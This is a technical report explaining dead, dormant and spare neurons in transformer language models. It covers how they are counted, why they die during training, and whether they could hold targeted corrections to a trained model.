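# Spare and dead neurons in large language models, and whether they can be repurposed for targeted edits

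## What is a neuron in a language model, and when is it dead or spare?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, belong to small computing units called neurons. Even a modest model has tens of thousands of them. Some never switch on across millions of words of test text. Others switch on all the time, yet researchers can remove them with little harm. Both kinds are of interest to anyone who wants to correct a single error in a finished model without retraining it, because they look like free space where a correction could go. However, a neuron that stays off during tests may still be needed, and even an unneeded neuron may be unsuitable for holding a correction.

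### Tokens, the residual stream and the feed-forward block

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer in turn adds to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

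Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between tokens. In "The capital of Australia is", for example, attention has to carry information about Australia to "is" before the model can answer there. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons' activations. Feed-forward blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

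### The plain neuron, with numbers

The original transformer used a function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, writes the whole block as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. The matrices hide the individual units, but the second multiplication is linear, so the same block is also a sum with one term per neuron:

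y = Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ + c

Here x is the residual stream entering the block, after a rescaling step called layer normalization. The incoming weights wᵢ and the bias bᵢ determine whether neuron i fires and how strongly. The outgoing weights vᵢ are a fixed direction, and the neuron adds a multiple of it to the stream. The term c is the same for every input.

This example uses a stream with three dimensions and x = (1, 2, −1), and leaves out c and the rescaling. Neuron A has incoming weights (1, 1, 0), bias −1 and outgoing weights (0.5, 0, −1). Its weighted sum is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so its activation is 2 and it contributes (1, 0, −2). Neuron B has incoming weights (0, −1, 1), bias 1 and outgoing weights (3, −1, 0). Its weighted sum is −2 − 1 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so it contributes nothing. The update is therefore (1, 0, −2), and the stream becomes (2, 2, −3). Changing neuron B's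 outgoing weights would not change the result for this token, which is why silent neurons appeal to someone planning an edit.

### Gated neurons, and why they are rarely exactly off

Most current models use a different block. *Prox*, a 2026 paper on speeding up these blocks, describes the version called SwiGLU as the most widely adopted, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among *Prox* (2026)'s examples. Without bias terms it reads:

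y = Σᵢ silu(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) vᵢ, where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gated neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its gate weights gᵢ and with its "up" weights uᵢ, applies SiLU (also known as Swish) to the first, and multiplies the two results. Because a gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of a plain neuron's two, Shazeer used a third fewer neurons in the gated blocks to keep the comparison fair. The gated blocks still predicted held-out text slightly better, though he offered no explanation for the improvement.

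A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its outgoing vector. Because of the multiplication, a gated neuron can either add or subtract the vector, depending on the context (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). For example, if the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is −3, the activation is 1.76 × −3, so the neuron subtracts about 5.3 times the vector.

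SiLU also has no exact off state, because it shrinks negative inputs towards zero without reaching it. If SiLU replaces ReLU in neuron B above, the weighted sum of −2 becomes an activation of about −0.24, so B now adds (−0.72, 0.24, 0) to the stream. An input of −10 would still give about −0.0005. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025), which proposes a design for sparser feed-forward blocks, reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative, which puts about 70% of the outputs close to zero. With ReLU, by contrast, *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) reports average rates of exact zeros that can exceed 90%. SiLU's small negative values can't safely be rounded to zero. Gerstner and Schütze warn against treating Swish as if it were ReLU, because they found neurons for which the weakly negative range clearly mattered.

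Anyone can check whether a ReLU neuron fired on a given text, but for a SiLU neuron somebody first has to choose a cut-off for what counts as firing. The cut-off is needed because SiLU is smooth, not because the neuron has a gate. One of Shazeer's variants puts ReLU inside the gate and gives exact zeros again, and some newer designs deliberately do the same. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes one called dReLU, which applies ReLU to both readings.

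### Keys and values

The formula specifies when a neuron fires and what it adds, but not what either means. Geva and colleagues call the incoming weights a key and the outgoing weights a value, by analogy with a lookup memory in which an input matches some keys better than others and retrieves a blend of their values. They conjecture that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

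Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text. For the keys, they sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and gave graduate students the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and checked whether the top one matched the token that followed the passage that activated the key most strongly. In the first ten layers, it almost never did. In the higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. They suggest that the lower layers may use different coordinates from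 the output, in which case the test would fail there whatever the values encode.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) introduces the key-value account as an interpretation, and it is best treated as one. The students saw only the strongest triggers, which probably made the neurons look more coherent than they are. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that neurons in Gemma 3 4B look coherent at their strongest activations, but noticeably less so when the examples come from the whole activation range. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports that some neurons respond to a token's position instead of textual patterns. Even if "value" is a poor name for vᵢ, changing vᵢ still changes what the model adds whenever neuron i fires.

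### Removing a neuron and measuring the damage

Ablation means removing a component, or fixing its output, to see what changes. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) ablates neurons in the usual way, by setting the activations of the chosen neurons to zero and leaving the others alone. In a gated block, the product of the two readings is set to zero. Either way, ablating neuron i deletes one term from the sum, so the block's output changes by exactly the activation times vᵢ. A small activation with a long outgoing vector can therefore change the block's output more than a large activation with a short one. Later layers may then amplify or absorb the change.

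Neurons also act in combination. A circuit is the set of components and connections that produce a given behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced neurons in Gemma 3 27B that are involved when the model expresses distress. Removing one component of a circuit may have little effect if another does the same job, so removing several neurons together may be harmful even if removing one is not.

Researchers mostly use two measures of how much harm an ablation did. The first, perplexity, reflects how badly a model predicts real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that came next. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Shazeer reported its logarithm, 1.677 for the plain ReLU block and 1.636 for SwiGLU. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code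 Language Models* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how removing around 400 neurons tied to one language affects the model's handling of the others.

KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. If the original model gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This makes it a stricter test than perplexity for an edit that should leave everything else unchanged, because it also detects changes in the probabilities of wrong tokens. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.5 before and after an edit, while two wrong tokens swap their probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Perplexity on that token does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 (with natural logarithms).

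### Dead, dormant and spare

A dead neuron is one whose activation is exactly zero on every token of a stated test sample. Voita and colleagues used the word this way for OPT, a family of ReLU models, with a sample of over 20 million tokens. The sample is part of the definition because a neuron that is dead on English prose may fire on computer code. A neuron can also be off for one input without being dead. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and the rest were off for that input only. The share of neurons that are off for a given token is the activation sparsity, and it can be high even in a layer with no dead neurons. The "dead features" of sparse autoencoders belong to a separate module, which researchers train to break a model's activations into simpler parts, and are not neurons of the model.

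A dormant neuron is one whose activation or effect stays below a stated small threshold on a stated sample, without being exactly zero. This is the nearest equivalent of "dead" for a SiLU model, and there is no standard threshold. Two papers from 2025 credit their tests to the same earlier work, by Sokar and colleagues, but the tests differ. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) divides a neuron's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer and counts the neuron as dormant if the ratio is at or below a chosen value. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) uses a fixed cutoff for the absolute activation, such as 0.00001. If every activation in a layer shrank to a millionth of its size, all of the layer's neurons would be dormant by the fixed test, but the ratios would not change. A neuron could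 also be mistaken for free by a test based on the mean, because one that activates strongly on only one token in a million gets a tiny score even though it may be essential for that token.

A neuron is spare if removing or overwriting it causes no measurable loss on a stated set of tests, whether or not it fires. A neuron that never fires on a sample of text is not necessarily spare. For example, a neuron might fire only on the name of a rare mineral. If a sample of twenty million tokens doesn't contain that name, the neuron counts as dead and ablating it changes nothing on the sample, but the model may still get worse at mineralogy. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their own dead neurons may be unable to fire at all or may match patterns too rare to have appeared in their data.

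An active neuron is not necessarily needed either. If its outgoing vector has almost zero length, it could fire on every token and still be spare. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest activations in the feed-forward blocks of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and set the rest to zero, to see how many they could zero before accuracy dropped by 1%. They conclude that a large portion of activations are effectively unused, and that larger models generally tolerate more zeroing. But their procedure picks the activations afresh for every token, so a neuron that loses its output on one token may keep it on the next, and the result does not identify any particular neuron as spare. By contrast, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a critical set of just three neurons in Gemma-7B.

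Even a truly spare neuron may be useless for a particular repair, because it can respond only to what the residual stream contains at that layer and token. In the sentence about Australia, the stream at "is" contains nothing about Australia until an attention block brings that information there. A neuron before that point would respond the same way if the sentence were about Austria. If two contexts produce the same vector x, no choice of incoming weights will make a neuron fire in one and stay off in the other. This matters in practice because Voita and colleagues found their dead neurons in the first half of the network, where attention has brought in less context. An edit can also overwrite a working neuron, but the model then loses whatever that neuron did before.

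## How many neurons are dead, and how is this measured?

Voita and colleagues made the best-known count of dead neurons, in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample of more than 20 million tokens came from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, European Parliament debates, legal documents, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange. The method takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, and a single GPU can process even the largest model one layer at a time.

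### The OPT models

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired, or about 25,000 of the more than 35,000 neurons in each layer. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had a larger share of dead neurons, and their live neurons also fired less often. The layers with the most dead neurons were the ones whose live neurons fired least often, so the dead neurons may be extreme cases of the rare firing in those layers rather than a separate class.

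Voita and colleagues explain the pattern by how many features each layer has to represent. Early layers deal mostly with shallow features, such as individual words and short phrases. These are limited in number, so a large model can give many of them their own neuron and still have neurons left over. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons, so few neurons stay idle. This would explain why dead neurons are concentrated in early layers and why larger models have more of them. It also fits the many token detectors (neurons that respond only to a particular word or its variants) in the same early layers.

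OPT-350M is an exception because it has no dead neurons. It is also the only model in the family that applies layer normalization after the attention and feed-forward blocks instead of before them. Voita and colleagues suggest that this difference is responsible, though they did not test this by training a version with the normalization moved. If they are right, a limited supply of shallow patterns can't be the whole explanation for dead neurons, because OPT-350M uses the same activation function and has the same kinds of words and phrases to represent. A dead-neuron count for one model is therefore weak evidence about another model of similar size.

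### What silence in 20 million tokens proves

A neuron that never fired may be unable to fire, or it may respond to a pattern too rare to appear in the sample. Voita and colleagues point out that both possibilities fit their explanation, since a neuron that responds to a very rare pattern would also have a dedicated function. But the difference matters for editing, because overwriting a neuron of the second kind could remove a function the model uses.

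Some arithmetic shows how much room the sample leaves for the second reading. Suppose that a neuron fires on a fraction p of all tokens, and that tokens are independent of one another. The probability that it stays silent for n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After 20 million silent tokens, the 95% upper limit on the firing rate is therefore

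p ≤ 3 / 20,000,000, or about one token in 6.7 million.

Voita and colleagues put OPT's training data at 180 billion tokens, which is 9,000 times the size of their sample. A neuron firing at the upper limit would fire about 27,000 times over that data. Even a neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would fire 1,800 times, and would have an 82% chance of appearing dead in the sample. The upper limit would fall to 100 firings over the training data only if the neuron never fired in a sample of 5.4 billion tokens.

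The bound is an upper limit, so all of the dead neurons may be truly unable to fire. But it also assumes that tokens are independent, and real tokens are far from it. Suppose the 20 million tokens come from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a neuron that responds to chess notation fires 20 times in every document about chess and never elsewhere. If the neuron never fires in this sample, we learn only that none of the 20,000 documents was about chess, which limits the share of chess documents to 3 in 20,000. The neuron could then fire on up to one in 333,000 tokens, or 540,000 times over the training data, which is twenty times the limit under independence. In general, the bound weakens by a factor of roughly the number of times the neuron fires whenever its subject comes up.

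Position causes a similar problem. Voita and colleagues noticed that some neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text. If a researcher cuts 20 million tokens into stretches of 2,048, each position occurs fewer than 10,000 times, so a neuron tied to one position and one kind of content has few chances to fire. The bound also assumes that the sample resembles the training data. If the sample leaves out a language or a type of document, researchers cannot use it to estimate how often a neuron would fire on that text, however long the sample is.

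Researchers who train sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), counting the features that stay silent within a single batch of text is unreliable because it often marks rare features as dead. The paper's main measure instead uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens and includes a recovery rate, the share of features silent in one window that become active in the next. A similar comparison would be useful for a model's own neurons. If many neurons that were silent in one sample fired in a second of the same size, the first sample was too short.

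Published percentages of dead neurons are hard to compare without the sample length. For example, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead if it stays silent for one training step of about a million tokens, and reports that over 30% are dead under its recommended sparsity penalty. If tokens are independent, a neuron that is silent for one million tokens could still have a firing rate of up to about one in 333,000. Some of those neurons might well have fired in a sample as long as the one used for OPT.

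### Thresholds in place of exact zero

In a ReLU model, a researcher only has to choose the sample. In a model with SiLU or a similar function, the researcher also has to choose a threshold, and several are in use.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, call a neuron "dead" if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every item of a dataset. Such a neuron is dormant in this report's terms. *Soft Reasoning* (2025), which compares ways of generating answers, counts a gated neuron in a LLaMA model as active when its gate's output is above zero. The two rules can disagree in both directions. If a neuron's gate reading is always −1, SiLU turns it into about −0.27, so the neuron is never active by the *Soft Reasoning* rule but is not dead by Singh and Sajjad's. If the gate reading varies between 0.05 and 0.15, SiLU's output stays positive but below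 0.1, so the neuron is always active by the *Soft Reasoning* rule but dead by Singh and Sajjad's.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) also provides evidence against treating everything below zero as off. It studies neurons whose weighted sums, before the activation function, are distributed very differently from a bell curve. In models with smooth activation functions, such as Llama and Pythia, most of the deviation is in the negative range, so a cutoff at zero would discard the values where these neurons are most unusual.

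A threshold can apply to a neuron's effect instead of its activation. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (2025) measures the size of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream by multiplying its activation by its outgoing vector and taking the length of the result. It then drops the neurons below a cut-off, which it sets as high as possible while keeping the length of their summed contributions, on average, to at most 20% of the length of the block's whole output.

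This is closer to what an editor needs, but the method selects neurons afresh for each input because it is meant to save computation. To identify dormant neurons this way, a researcher would have to check that each one stays below the cut-off throughout a large sample, and would face the same sampling problem.

### Counts in newer models

Singh and Sajjad applied their rule to several models that do not use ReLU, and compared them with OPT-6.7B, for which they required exact zeros. They used five English datasets covering reading comprehension, toxic comments, everyday physical reasoning, sentence completion and film reviews. They examined only the first, middle and last blocks of each model. The table gives the share of neurons that never left the permitted range.

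| Model | Activation function | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the OPT row, as in the earlier study, silent neurons are common near the input and rare from the middle onwards. The three gated families have almost none. In Llama-2-7B, 0.05% of the 11,008 neurons in each block is about five. The low figures are more trustworthy than the high ones because the sample was narrow, which can only inflate the count. A neuron that has gone above 0.1 once on film reviews is not dormant by this definition, and adding computer code to the sample cannot make it so.

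Gated models may still have spare neurons that the table does not count. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, gives a value within 0.1 of zero for every input below about −1.5, whereas SiLU does so only for inputs below about −3.5 or very close to zero. With identical weighted sums, a GELU neuron would therefore more easily count as dead under the fixed range of ±0.1, which may explain part of the gap between Phi-2 and Llama. Singh and Sajjad also measured the output of the activation function alone. A gated neuron multiplies this output by its "up" reading, so a neuron could count as alive even if the "up" reading kept the product close to zero.

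Their main interest was quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, but it barely changed the number of dead neurons. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead in the original model, compared with 23.45% with 8-bit weights and 23.43% with 4-bit weights. Small errors in the weights evidently do not activate many dead neurons, at least on this sample.

The gated models in the table may not represent current ones. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examined open-weight models trained with Muon, a recent and increasingly popular optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). The study found a noticeable group of dead neurons in every model, mostly in the early layers. It found none in fine-grained experts, the small feed-forward blocks that some models have in large numbers and use only a few at a time. *Aurora* defines death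 by learning as well as output. A component counts as dead if it persistently receives both a weak training signal and small updates, so the percentages would not be directly comparable with those for OPT or Llama. But the dead neurons are again concentrated in the early layers, even though these models come from a different period and were trained with a different method.

Singh and Sajjad examined only three blocks in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, so their results don't cover the rest of the first half of each network, where most of OPT's dead neurons were. Anyone editing one of these models would still need to count dead neurons in each layer, using a sample much broader than five English tasks.

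### High sparsity without dead neurons

Researchers have measured activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are off for a given token, far more often than they have measured dead neurons. Activation sparsity is often high, but it is not a count of unused neurons.

In their zeroing tests on models without exact zeros, Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations in a layer until these make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute size, then set the rest to zero. For example, if five neurons have activations of size 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 10. With a fraction of 90%, the first three are kept and the other two are set to zero, for a sparsity of 40%. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks.

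When Szatkowski and colleagues applied the procedure to activations as defined here, the product of the gate and up readings, the critical sparsity was 50% in Gemma3-1B, 74% in Gemma3-27B and 52% in Llama 3.1-8B. In the Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 47% in the smallest to 72% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 66% at 32 billion. Gemma3-27B tolerated only 53% when they applied the procedure to the gate output alone. Further training to follow instructions raised that model's critical sparsity for the product from 74% to 84%. The tolerance also varied by task, so a level that is safe on one set of tests may not be safe on another.

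*Prox* reports similar results using perplexity to measure damage. In most of the ten models tested, zeroing the smallest 70% of activations for each token raised perplexity by less than 3%. Like the critical sparsities, the 70% applies to each token separately, so it is not the share of neurons that could be removed for all tokens.

The distinction is easier to see in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU and so has activations that are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's activations on 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each, just over a million tokens in all. On average, 92.73% of the activations were exactly zero, although squaring may have rounded a few very small values down to zero. Averages for individual layers ranged from 86% or lower to 97% or higher.

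Each feed-forward block of Nemotron-H has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 of them are on for a typical token. This activation sparsity doesn't determine how many neurons are dead. If the same 1,560 neurons were on for every token, the remaining 19,940 or so would be dead. If each neuron were instead on for 7.27% of the tokens, it would fire about 76,000 times in the sample, and none would be dead.

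Sparsity limits how many neurons can be dead, because a dead neuron outputs zero on every token. In one of Nemotron-H's layers, the least sparse text had 84% zeros, so anywhere from none to 84% of that layer's neurons could be dead. Zhu and colleagues note that different tokens activate different neurons, which means that not all of the zeros come from dead neurons, but they do not count the neurons that never fired.

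Evidence from other models also suggests that different neurons are active on different tokens. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, set small activations to zero and measured the share of units that remained active on every token of a text. The share fell roughly exponentially as the text grew longer, as one would expect if the active set keeps changing. Counting dead neurons requires a different measurement, the number of units that were active on no token. For a ReLU model, this takes one extra bit of memory per neuron, set to 1 the first time the neuron fires and never reset. For a model with a smooth activation function, one could store each neuron's largest absolute activation, which would also let other researchers apply their own thresholds.

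## Why do neurons die, and can training revive them?

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the prediction error (the loss) changes as the weight increases. If increasing a weight would raise the loss, the optimizer lowers the weight, and vice versa. A weight with a gradient of zero doesn't change. Every weight of a dead ReLU neuron has a gradient of zero, so a neuron that dies early in training tends to stay dead.

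### The zero-gradient trap

A plain neuron adds ReLU(zᵢ)vᵢ to the output of its block, where zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. By the chain rule, each token contributes these gradients:

- outgoing weights vᵢ: ReLU(zᵢ) δ
- incoming weights wᵢ: 1[zᵢ > 0] (δ·vᵢ) x
- bias bᵢ: 1[zᵢ > 0] (δ·vᵢ)

The factor 1[zᵢ > 0] is the slope of ReLU, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so all three gradients are zero for any token where the neuron is off. The gradient for a training step is a sum over tokens, so if the neuron is off for all of them, all three gradients are exactly zero for that step.

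In the earlier example with neurons A and B, x = (1, 2, −1). If δ = (−1, 0, 0), raising the first entry of the output would lower the loss. Neuron A has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights (0.5, 0, −1), so its outgoing weights get the gradient (−2, 0, 0) and its incoming weights get (−0.5, −1, 0.5). Neuron B, with outgoing weights (3, −1, 0), would be more useful here because each unit of its activation would lower the loss by about 3, compared with 0.5 for A. But B is off for this token, so its gradients are zero. B can still learn from another token if it fires there, but a dead neuron doesn't fire on any token.

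Many optimizers also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small percentage at each step regardless of its gradient. This changes a dead neuron's weights but rarely revives the neuron. In a block without biases, shrinking wᵢ brings a negative wᵢ·x closer to zero but leaves it negative. Decay can revive a neuron whose bias is positive and exempt from the decay, because the weighted sum then rises towards the bias.

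The other way a dead neuron can revive is through a change in its input, x. Earlier layers keep learning, so x changes, and a single token with a positive weighted sum is enough to restore a gradient. Neurons near the start of the network have fewer layers before them, which may be one reason dead neurons are concentrated there.

Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, proved that a single ReLU neuron can get stuck even with L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights, equivalent to weight decay under plain gradient descent). The neuron is trained to match a target neuron on random inputs. It starts with a bias of zero or below and weights pointing directly away from the target's. With a suitably low target bias, a small step size and a moderate penalty, its average error always stays above that of a neuron that always outputs zero.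 If a reset rule instead redraws the weights at random whenever the neuron's average activation falls below a threshold, the average error tends towards zero, under some conditions on the target. The rule is idealized because it requires knowing the neuron's true average activation.

The zero gradient explains why neurons stay dead, but not what first pushed their weighted sums below zero on every input. Voita and colleagues counted dead neurons in finished OPT models, so we can't tell from their counts when or why those neurons died.

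### Gated neurons

A neuron with a ReLU gate gets stuck in the same way. When the gate is closed, the neuron's activation is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. The gradient of the "up" weights is multiplied by the gate's output, and the gradient of the gate weights is multiplied by the slope of ReLU, so both are zero too.

With SiLU, the gradients for one token are:

- outgoing weights vᵢ: silu(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) δ
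- "up" weights uᵢ: (δ·vᵢ) silu(gᵢ·x) x
- gate weights gᵢ: (δ·vᵢ) silu′(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) x

Here silu′ is the slope of SiLU. It is about 1.09 at a gate reading of 2, −0.09 at −2 and −0.0004 at −10. A neuron with a gate reading of −10 therefore still gets a gradient, but it is about 2,700 times weaker than at 2. Below about −1.28, SiLU falls as its input rises, so when a larger output would reduce the loss, gradient descent can push the gate reading even lower, away from the range where the neuron switches on.

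How much a weak gradient matters depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so gradients that are small but consistent can still produce steps of normal size. Muon instead processes a whole weight matrix at once, equalizing the strength of the update's main directions but not the size of each row's update. In the gate and "up" matrices, each row belongs to one neuron. Dewulf and colleagues prove that if a row's averaged gradient has length ε, its update has length at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of the averaged gradient matrix (its strength in its weakest direction). A neuron with weak gradients can therefore get small updates, keep contributing little and keep getting weak gradients.

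Dewulf and colleagues offer this explanation for the dead neurons they found in released models. Their criteria were a very weak training signal and an average activation below 5% of the layer's median, so these neurons are dormant rather than exactly silent. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters and a gate based on GELU, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons met the criteria, nearly all in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of the 8,192 neurons in the first block met them, or 29%. More than 99% of these neurons met the criteria on web text, code and mathematics, which makes it less likely that they specialize in one of these subjects. But Dewulf and colleagues call the check preliminary, because in a finished model a weak training signal may also mean that a neuron has settled on a stable feature.

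### Why fine-tuning cannot recruit a dead neuron

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, is the usual way to change a trained model. If a ReLU neuron is off on every token of the examples used to teach a correction, it gets no gradient. Fine-tuning then makes the correction by changing other weights, including those of neurons that fire on these examples and may also affect the model's output on other inputs. If the editor freezes every weight except the dead neuron's, only weight decay, if used, can change the model.

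To use a neuron that never fires on the correction's examples, an editor has to set its incoming weights directly or replace them with random ones that make it fire on some of those examples. A neuron that is dead only on a general sample may fire on the correction's examples. Fine-tuning can then change it, but it may already have a function there. In a SiLU model, fine-tuning can in principle recruit a dormant neuron, but nothing directs the changes to that neuron rather than to busier ones with larger gradients.

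### How a sparsity penalty kills neurons

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, by Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA, provides the most detailed recent record of neurons dying in language models. The researchers wanted most activations to be zero so that a model could skip the computation for those neurons. They used gated blocks with ReLU in the gate and added an L1 penalty to the training loss. This penalty is the average absolute activation over all layers, tokens and neurons, multiplied by a coefficient. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens for each of eight coefficient values, from zero to 10⁻⁴.

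Without the penalty, an average token activated 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a block. With the recommended coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, it activated 29, and more neurons were dead. The share of over 30% mentioned earlier is the average across layers at this coefficient, or over 47,000 neurons in all 28 layers. Larger coefficients killed more neurons. Cetin and colleagues counted the dead neurons behind the 30% figure over single training steps of about a million tokens.

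Most of these neurons died early in training, and the dead share, like the sparsity, settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps. The learning rate, which scales the size of the updates, peaked at step 600, so many neurons probably died while the updates were near their largest. The penalty may also help explain the early deaths. It pushes every active neuron towards zero on every token, while the prediction loss provides little consistent push to keep a neuron on at the start of training, when its outgoing weights are random. Once the gate is closed for every token, neither the prediction loss nor the penalty produces a gradient. Weight decay can't reopen the gate either, because these blocks have no biases.

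### Two ways to prevent it

Cetin and colleagues first tried delaying the penalty. They trained for 5,000 steps without it, then raised the coefficient steadily over another 5,000 to 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the recommended value (their text says ten times). Almost no neurons died. This supports the idea that neurons are most vulnerable early in training, since they survived a much stronger penalty after having time to learn. But the number of active neurons kept rising during training and ended at 108 per token, which removed nearly all of the speed gain. In early experiments, raising the coefficient further made training unstable.

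The second remedy was to reinitialize the gates of dead neurons. After every training step, Cetin and colleagues found the neurons whose gate reading had always been negative and replaced their gate weights with a mixture:

new gate weights = 0.9 × old gate weights + 0.1 × random noise

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the model's initial weights. Mixing it in once changes little, but the step repeats while the neuron stays dead, and after 20 steps only about 12% of the old weights remain. Once the neuron fires, the procedure stops and ordinary gradients update its weights. The "up" weights and outgoing weights stay the same throughout the procedure. This method also eliminated almost all dead neurons, without increasing the number of active neurons per token.

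The table compares the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is averaged over seven reasoning and common-sense tasks. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Training recipe | Final coefficient | Active neurons per token | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 |
| Penalty from the start | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 |
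| Penalty with reinitialized gates | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 |
| Delayed penalty | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 |

### Does preventing death improve the model?

Reviving dead neurons or preventing their death made very little difference to performance in these experiments. Reinitializing the gates raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but left cross-entropy 0.001 worse. Cetin and colleagues call this a small boost, but they treat a 0.3-point gap between their 2-billion-parameter models as random variation, so the gain may be random too. With the delayed penalty, cross-entropy improved slightly while accuracy fell. That run changed both the timing and the strength of the penalty, so it can't isolate the effect of preventing neuron death.

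A model that performs about as well with 30% of its neurons dead evidently had more neurons than it needed for these tasks and this amount of training. This is mildly encouraging for targeted edits, because overwriting such neurons probably does little harm to performance. But it is not evidence that a revived neuron can store a particular correction. Although the revived neurons fired, the scores changed little, so there is no sign that they learned much that the other neurons had not.

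The results from models trained with Muon are mixed. Dewulf and colleagues designed Aurora, an optimizer that makes the updates to all neurons in a block equally large while keeping Muon's equalized directions. It prevented neuron death in all their experiments. At 1.1 billion parameters, the Aurora model averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks, and the Muon model averaged 56.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, the Aurora model scored 38.8% and the Muon model 29.7%.

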